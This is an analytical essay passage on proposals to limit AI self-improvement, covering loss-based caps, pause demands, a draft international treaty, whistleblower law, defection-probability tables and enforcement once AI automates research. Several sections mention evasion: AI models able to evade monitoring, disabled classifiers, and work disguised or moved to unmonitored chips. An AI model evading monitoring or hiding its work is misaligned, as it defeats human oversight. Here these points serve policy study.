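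Pachocki had suggested a way to measure this eight days earlier. It uses perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, measured before the later stages of its training. The score is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among, so lower is better. Researchers usually quote its logarithm, called the loss. The loss of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when they began to solve open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

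Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would promise not to cross a common limit until they understood their models better and had better tools for monitoring them. But Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, noted that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be or when it should apply. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Stephen Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on online learning, called the later essay a fancy way of saying that "there are no limits". That is too harsh if the companies agree on a number, but until they do, there is no specific limit to comply with or break.

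Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea, published Anthropic's loss figures and agreed that companies had to avoid "recursive self-improvement without human oversight". But he objected to using loss as the measure because it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them well. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower capability score (137 against 149), so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

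Kaplan also thought companies could easily make the number look worse without weakening the model (凤凰网, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*, 2026). A cap on the early stage would push them to do more reinforcement learning, which he considered more likely to make a model behave in unintended ways. He would also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

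This dispute is about scope, and it is more promising than the one in virology. Pachocki and Kaplan both accept the aim and have published data that companies usually keep secret, and Kaplan's objections are specific enough for others to check. But each company measures loss on its own private code, so the two sets of figures cannot be compared. Both men also work for companies whose next products a limit might block, so outsiders will find it hard to tell when their advice is disinterested.

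### Calls to stop now

Some researchers think none of these proposals goes far enough. One is Eli Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China refused, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead.

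Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long it will take to make very capable AI safe. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, and that the American lead over China might be long enough to allow it. Lifland thinks it will take many years, longer than any lead, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. Neither has strong evidence for his estimate, since nobody has solved the problem before.

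The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström has compared AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who in his view has to stop the car. He first took Amodei's September essay as a proposal to slow down to 50 km/h, but changed this to 85 after reading about the 14 days (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

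### Has support produced restraint?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, published a letter asking all AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed, including well-known AI researchers, but no leading company announced a pause. Elon Musk, who also signed, announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

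Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have used the time well. In his view, the models of the day could not act coherently in the world and could hardly deceive anyone, so studying their dangers would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable point about safety research, though a pause might also have given governments time to write rules. If he is right, the failure of the 2023 letter is poor evidence of what companies will do now that their models are worth studying.

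In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it takes as its models become more capable. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the company abandoned promises to pause unsafe development and removed key tripwires for recursive self-improvement. The institute is hostile to Anthropic, but the June statement is consistent with its account. The earlier promise apparently depended on whether Anthropic's own work was safe, while the June offer depended on what its rivals did.

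The institute was publicising a statement that public figures had signed in November, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signatories included Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and several Nobel laureates. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute and also signed, accused Anthropic of warning the public about self-improvement while boasting to investors that it was a "competitive advantage". His colleague Anthony Aguirre wanted the company to stop immediately and to push for a law making its competitors stop too.

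The signatures do not show that everyone on the list wants a ban. The sentence the institute quotes calls for curbing Anthropic's political influence and rejecting its "reckless bid for technological dominance". A founder of a rival company could agree with that and still oppose any limit on his own research.

Amodei's November essay gives Anthropic's reasons for carrying on. He considers a pause infeasible. He also considers it undesirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because the benefits are so great. He believes it is possible to build AI safely, and writes that the company would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also argues that a careful company at the front of the field makes the others more careful. These reasons are consistent with one another and may be right, but almost any company could use them to justify almost any pace, and no outsider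 can check whether Anthropic's leaders still believe they can build AI safely.

OpenAI and Anthropic have since shown some restraint, however. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost", The Rupture Brief reported. The pause came soon after the Hugging Face incident, so it may have been prompted more by an accident than by support for limits. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted this. It also held back the general release of new models until it had better defences against misuse, and it is moving more than 100 staff, including senior capability researchers, to safety and security work.

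Most of these measures restrict what Anthropic trains or sells. Only the 14-day wait directly restricts the use of AI to improve AI, and it is less than a quarter as long as the shortest period Amodei recommends for everyone. The Straits Times saw this as a sign of pressure from investors.

Lifland has estimated what each measure would achieve. All of these figures come from his group's model of AI progress, and he stresses that they are very uncertain:

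| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research |
|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait, as Amodei recommends for the industry | About 2 months |
| 14-day wait, if it continues while AI progress accelerates | About 2 weeks |
| Six-week delay to training | 2–3 days, to the arrival of dangerous capabilities |

The last figure measures how much AI slows down, whereas Amodei was describing a company's competitive position when he called six weeks "very substantial", since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic may lose customers and part of its lead in a six-week delay, but its researchers go on finding better methods that they can use in January, so a company can give up a good deal commercially while slowing AI very little.

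It is also hard to say how much researchers' opinions contributed to any of this. Amodei describes one way they might matter. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then usually become more interested in the practice. He is praising his own strategy and gives no figures, but skilled AI researchers are scarce, so the effect is plausible. So far, researchers have used this influence mainly when choosing between employers that are all automating AI research, and *Pacing the Frontier* did not ask its signatories to refuse any work.

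## What could researchers' support do for enforcing limits on AI self-improvement?

Besides signing a statement, an AI researcher who supports a limit can refuse forbidden work or report a colleague who does it, but she first has to know what the limit forbids. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty that cites Asilomar as a precedent, sets out a prohibition in detail. Aaron Scher and three colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence.

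### What the draft agreement would prohibit

Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop AI from becoming more capable until researchers knew how to make superintelligence safe, which might take decades. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 calculations. That ban would not work for long by itself, because better algorithms have been cutting the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. Article VIII therefore restricts research as well. It covers:

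- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase its capabilities or dramatically reduce the computation it needs
- ways to spread training across many small sites, where it could escape monitoring
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on particular applications, such as diagnosing disease, could continue. An international body would classify restricted work as either prohibited or controlled, meaning allowed under monitoring. The body could also move the boundary as AI changed, a power that Germany's embryo law gives no regulator. Each country would have to stop people in its territory from doing, funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research.

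Much of this research looks like ordinary software work. Suppose an engineer rewrites the training code for a cancer-detection model and finds that it now needs half as much computation. If the same trick works for general-purpose models, she has done restricted research without intending to, and people could argue for months about whether the saving is "dramatic". Like gain-of-function rules, Article VIII depends on what work leads to, so it would probably cause similar disputes about scope. The draft partly allows for this by requiring each country to set up a secure way to report accidental discoveries. Scher (2026) adds in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that better training data can also make models more capable, and that improvements in data may be hard to define in an agreement.

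Officials would need researchers' help to draw a usable boundary, and many of the experts work for the companies that it would restrict.

Governments are not close to adopting such a treaty. In September 2026 more than 20 national leaders and ministers signed a much milder text, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They called for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reports of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification, but they did not ask anyone to stop any research. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September.

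### Thousands of people and eight chips

How much a government would need insiders depends on how many people could do the prohibited research and how easily outsiders could detect it. Scher thinks there are thousands or tens of thousands of relevant researchers. The draft agreement puts the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000 and attendance at the top AI conferences at about 70,000. The group that matters most may be far smaller. David Luan, who ran an AI laboratory at Amazon, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a leading model.

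The equipment is harder to track than the people. AI researchers often measure computing power in Nvidia H100 chips. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind two well-known models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3, which found that around half took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s to develop. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. The draft agreement requires monitoring only for clusters of more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Its drafters consider lowering the limit to eight, but around half of the innovations in the study would still have fallen below it.

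However, a small experiment rarely settles whether an idea is useful. People in the industry report that many ideas work well in small tests but fail in large ones, and several of the most important innovations bring different benefits at different scales. Testing whether an idea improves a leading model requires many more chips, and large clusters are much easier to detect. The drafters think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with around 10,000 H100s, but that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

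### Which measures need willing researchers?

Scher lists 28 measures that governments could use to check or encourage compliance. Some depend on what researchers are willing to say, and others on gatekeepers who control something the research needs.

| Measure | Who has to cooperate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowing | Anyone who knows about the work | Perhaps nobody else knows, or those who do are afraid |
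| Interviews | Researchers and officials | They can lie, and lie detectors are unreliable |
| Signed statements of compliance | Several employees of each company | A skilled violator could arrange false ones |
| Resident auditors | The company and the auditors | They work only in organisations that inspectors know about |
| Automated review of code and AI use | Companies and data centres | Users can disguise the work or use unmonitored chips |
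| Monitoring of chip production | A few manufacturers | It cannot find chips that are already hidden |

Answering an interviewer's questions takes less courage than whistleblowing. Many researchers who would never contact an inspector might still find it hard to lie to one, particularly if they support the rule. He Jiankui's confidants could keep quiet because no official asked them anything. But interviewers have to know whom to ask, and a violator will lie, as Martin Cline did.

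Scher suggests that each high-risk company should regularly submit a statement, signed by at least five employees from different divisions, that it is doing no prohibited research. If each of five employees has a 30% chance of refusing to sign a false statement, the chance that at least one refuses is 83%. This assumes that managers do not pick the signatories for their loyalty and that all five know what the company is doing. An employee who does not know about prohibited research in another division might sign a false statement in good faith.

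Auditors and automated checks depend less on researchers' goodwill. American nuclear power stations have had resident government inspectors since 1978, whether or not their engineers approve. But auditors at an AI company would benefit from supportive staff, because a large company has far more code and experiments than a few outsiders can review, and an employee could tell them where to look. The biosafety committee in San Francisco had little help of this kind with the insulin experiment.

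Scher expects automated checks to work best at companies that have declared themselves, and whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective ways to find secret projects. Insiders would therefore matter most where the gatekeepers have no access.

### Whistleblower law in late 2026

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that the law could have done little for him. Federal law protects government employees who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but it generally protects private-sector employees only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most state laws cover only reports of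 lawbreaking, though New York's is broader.

California's AI safety law, SB 53, protects people who disclose safety risks, but only if the risk could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. Late amendments also narrowed the group of workers it protects, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The European Union's AI Act extends existing whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act.

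Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would protect private-sector AI employees who disclose a substantial and specific danger, even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would provide almost the same protections and extend them to contractors. Both were still proposals on 20 August, when Sayidali and colleagues called them an encouraging first step but found significant gaps.

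A statutory prohibition on AI research would itself improve protection for whistleblowers, because an employee who reported banned research would be reporting lawbreaking, which many existing laws already cover. An employee who reported that Anthropic had broken its voluntary 14-day wait might have no such protection. The draft agreement would go much further by cancelling any contract that stops people from reporting violations and offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. It does not promise them money, because its drafters feared this would look like paying citizens to betray their countries. Scher is more favourable to rewards. He points to the American financial regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

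Protecting employees who report problems does little if nobody acts on their reports. On 29 September 2026, The New York Times reported that leaders at OpenAI had dismissed staff concerns about how loosely the company supervised its model tests, because they did not want to delay releases. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes this report and an accord that the leaders of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed with President Trump the same day. The accord commits the companies to independent external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. The White House has since told developers to hire the auditors by 31 December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Employees may then be able to warn someone outside management, though the law may not protect them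 if they do.

Congress may soon create an AI regulator. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, count three serious bills, all of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. They report that the sponsor of one bill, the FRONTIER Act, revised it in November to include catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, write that the Democrats, who won both houses that month, seem eager to investigate AI companies.

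Under the draft agreement, inspectors could enter a suspected site within 24 hours, but only after the Executive Council agreed by consensus. This is a weakness because the Council's first members would be the United States and China, and either could block an inspection of its own laboratories even if a whistleblower had strong evidence. The other country would then have to rely on its own intelligence agencies.

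### How likely is a defection?

The table gives the chance of at least one defection in a year, using the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − p)^n. It covers the 5,000 technical staff of the leading companies and a broader field of 50,000. The values of p are invented.

| Chance that each researcher defects in a year | 5,000 researchers | 50,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | Nearly 100% |
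| 1 in 10,000 | 39% | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 39% |

Even in the smaller field, keeping the annual risk of a defection near 5% would require that no more than about one researcher in 100,000 defect each year. No survey suggests that scientists comply this reliably. In the Dutch survey described earlier, even fabrication, which hardly anyone defends, was far more common than that. Over twenty years, a defection rate of one in 100,000 a year would still give a 63% chance of at least one defection among 5,000 researchers.

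A government should therefore expect some researchers to defect, however popular the limit is. In AI, one defection is not enough to defeat the prohibition, because building a superintelligence takes more than a single clever algorithm. The number of defectors and whether they can work together matter more than whether anyone defects at all. In a field of 50,000 researchers, lowering p from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 hardly changes the chance of at least one defection, but it cuts the expected number of defectors each year from 50 to five.

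### One researcher or two hundred

If each person has a chance r of reporting, the earlier formula, 1 − (1 − r)^m, gives these chances of at least one report.

| People who know | r = 0.1% | r = 1% | r = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 2% | 19% |
| 20 | 2% | 18% | 88% |
| 200 | 18% | 87% | Nearly 100% |

A project with 200 participants is realistic, since the paper that introduced DeepSeek-V3 lists 199 authors. At r = 0.1%, a project of that size would probably stay secret, but if researchers' support for a prohibition raised r to 1%, it would probably be exposed. The same change would make almost no difference to two friends with a small cluster, and none to somebody working alone, who has no colleague to report her.

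The lone researcher will also struggle to test her idea at scale, though she can develop it on a few chips. If she takes it to a large data centre that inspectors monitor, they could discover it by checking all training there for unfamiliar methods, as Scher also proposes. She could instead approach a foreign government or publish the idea online. Publishing would probably identify her, but it would also make the idea available to everyone who might use it. If researchers in the field supported the prohibition, fewer of them would be willing to develop the idea further.

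State secrecy can make r far smaller than any value in the table. If 30,000 people knew about a secret programme and each had a one in 10,000 chance of exposing it, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of them did. Yet Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people, stayed secret for years, perhaps because many employees did not know what the programme was for and the rest feared punishment. The draft agreement's offer of asylum is meant for people who fear such punishment, but they would have to reach another country to use it.

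A secret programme would also have to recruit researchers. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, argues that because so few people can advance the frontier, others might notice if a government hired the best of them and they disappeared from view. In the 1940s, Soviet physicists noticed that American papers on fission had become scarce and correctly inferred that the United States had a secret bomb programme.

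### Would effort fall to 1–10%?

Scher expects that if AI research of this kind became a crime, total effort on it would fall to roughly 1–10% of its former level. He calls the figure speculative and says it depends on how credible enforcement is. He expects the drop because most people and companies obey the law, the work would carry a stigma, and investors would withdraw their money.

The guess gets some support from the fertility clinics that stopped injecting donor-egg material when American regulators demanded applications. The loss of investment is probably the strongest of the three reasons, because training a leading model is expensive. Stigma depends on researchers' opinions. If they thought the law was foolish, they might see a colleague who broke it as a hero, and Scher's lower figure would be hard to believe.

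Suppose he is right and progress in algorithms falls in proportion to effort. If algorithms improve threefold each year at full effort, a tenfold improvement takes about two years, but it would take about 21 years at 10% of the effort and 210 years at 1%. But Barnett cites estimates of current progress as high as sixtyfold a year. At that rate, 10% of the effort would produce a tenfold improvement in less than six years.

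Under the draft agreement, training becomes illegal at 10^24 calculations, which 16 unmonitored H100s would need about two years to reach. After a tenfold improvement in algorithms, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in about ten weeks.

Progress might also fall by less than effort does. Rival companies often solve the same problem separately, so losing 90% of the researchers would not remove 90% of the discoveries. Progress would also depend on how the remaining researchers were organized. If 1% to 10% of 5,000 researchers continued, that would leave 50 to 500 people. They might achieve little working alone or in pairs without funding, but if one government employed them all, they could form a team as large as the one that built DeepSeek-V3.

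### How well do the earlier cases fit AI?

Asilomar shows that scientists may accept prohibitions voluntarily, but the biologists' moratorium lasted only seven months. During a halt of several decades, most of the researchers who had agreed to it would retire, and their successors would have had no say in it. The successors might still accept it, since American researchers came to take the rules on human subjects for granted after about two decades. But those rules let people continue their research, while Article VIII would require many AI researchers to give up their field. The drafters suggest paying these researchers to do something else, as an international centre founded in 1994 did for Soviet weapons scientists.

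The financial stakes are also much higher. Competition to clone one valuable gene was enough to strain the recombinant DNA guidelines in 1977. Anthropic's first public share offering, in November 2026, valued the company at $1.3 trillion, according to Hashim and colleagues. Large companies can still be easier to regulate than academics, as the encryption controls showed, because they sell their products openly. But the comparison is weakest for self-improvement, because a company that uses AI to speed up its own research sells nothing that a customs officer or a customer could examine.

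Secrecy also makes limits on AI research harder to enforce. Biologists in 1974 had to publish to get credit, which would have exposed a violation. AI companies keep many of their best methods secret and reward researchers with salaries and shares, so a researcher can benefit from a forbidden discovery without anyone outside the company learning of it.

If Luan is right that fewer than 150 people can be trusted to build a leading model, the people whose refusal would matter most could agree face to face, as about 150 scientists did at Asilomar. The whole field, with tens of thousands of researchers, is too large for that.

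The closest precedents for rivalry between states are the 1939 attempt to keep fission research secret and Biopreparat, and neither is encouraging. Joliot's distrust of other physicists helped to defeat the 1939 attempt, and American and Chinese researchers have at least as much reason to distrust one another. The draft agreement tries to solve this by letting each country interview the other's researchers. Barnett points out that states may refuse to open classified research programmes to inspectors, and that refusing would raise the same suspicion whether or not they had anything to hide. Researchers could also move to a country that does not cooperate.

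US law would complicate a ban on publishing. Article VIII would forbid publishing and teaching some kinds of code, but the Sixth Circuit ruled in Peter Junger's case that the First Amendment protects source code, and that ruling still stands. The drafters cite the "born secret" rule, which classifies information about nuclear weapons from the moment anyone thinks of it, even in a private laboratory. But the courts have never settled whether that rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. The drafters also cite the encryption controls, which hindered companies but failed to keep the methods secret. A ban on running large experiments would probably be easier to defend in court than a ban on describing them.

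Voluntary restraint carries a legal risk that the biologists and virologists did not face. A week after Amodei called for a slowdown in September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had broken antitrust law by coordinating the slowdown. The suit may fail, but until a court decides, company lawyers have a reason to discourage the agreements that many researchers want. A statute would remove that reason.

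### When AI systems do the research

These calculations assume that AI research needs many people. If AI systems did most of it, a project that once needed 200 people might need 20. With r at 1%, the chance that somebody reports it would fall from 87% to 18%, and with only two people it would be 2%. To bring the chance back to 87% with two people, greater support among researchers would have to raise r to about 63%, and a violator can surely find two people less likely to report than that.

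Automation also removes the need to persuade anyone to take part. A government that cannot recruit enough willing experts could copy a capable model instead. Barnett explains that a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but a single cluster of a few chips to run. Nobody could prove to a rival government that every copy of the model had been deleted. The possible violators would then include everyone with the model and enough chips, rather than just the few thousand people with rare skills, and p in the defection formula would have to cover people who had never thought of themselves as AI researchers.

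When MIRI's researchers wrote the draft agreement in 2025, they noted that existing AI did not obviously seem able to do research that would advance the creation of superintelligence, which made verification easier. They warned that verification would become harder the longer governments waited. METR's finding in November 2026 that AI had nearly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic suggests that the easier period is already ending.

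Automation could plausibly make enforcement easier. Scher points out that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer moral and legal objections than monitoring people. Few democracies would let inspectors record everything a scientist said or wrote, but a company can log every instruction its models receive and every line of code they produce, and software can search the logs for forbidden research. Many AI companies already check for prohibited uses this way, and Scher thinks it would be fairly easy to add AI research to the list. A complete log would also be better evidence than a frightened employee's memory. Companies could also train models to refuse restricted research, although current methods are not robust.

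This argument is persuasive for companies that accept inspection. An inspector could monitor the chips their models work on, even though their researchers can hide an idea in a private conversation. The argument is much weaker for a secret data centre, where nobody keeps logs for inspectors and the few people present have chosen to be there. Scher considers these data centres the most difficult challenge. Even at a cooperative company, he expects it to be very hard to prove to outsiders that monitoring covers everything. Users may also disguise forbidden work as something permitted.

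Employees who believed in the limit could help enforce it even after AI had taken over the research, because people would still have to run the monitoring and respond to its warnings. Engineers might know if someone had switched off a classifier or left a cluster off the inspectors' list, but there would be few of them, and their employer would choose them.

Researchers' power to refuse will therefore likely shrink as their companies automate the work. At present, a leading company that lost several dozen of its best people over a broken limit would have trouble replacing them. Barnett classifies a failure of research restrictions as difficult to reverse, but the development of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. He counts models that can substantially automate AI research as catastrophically dangerous.
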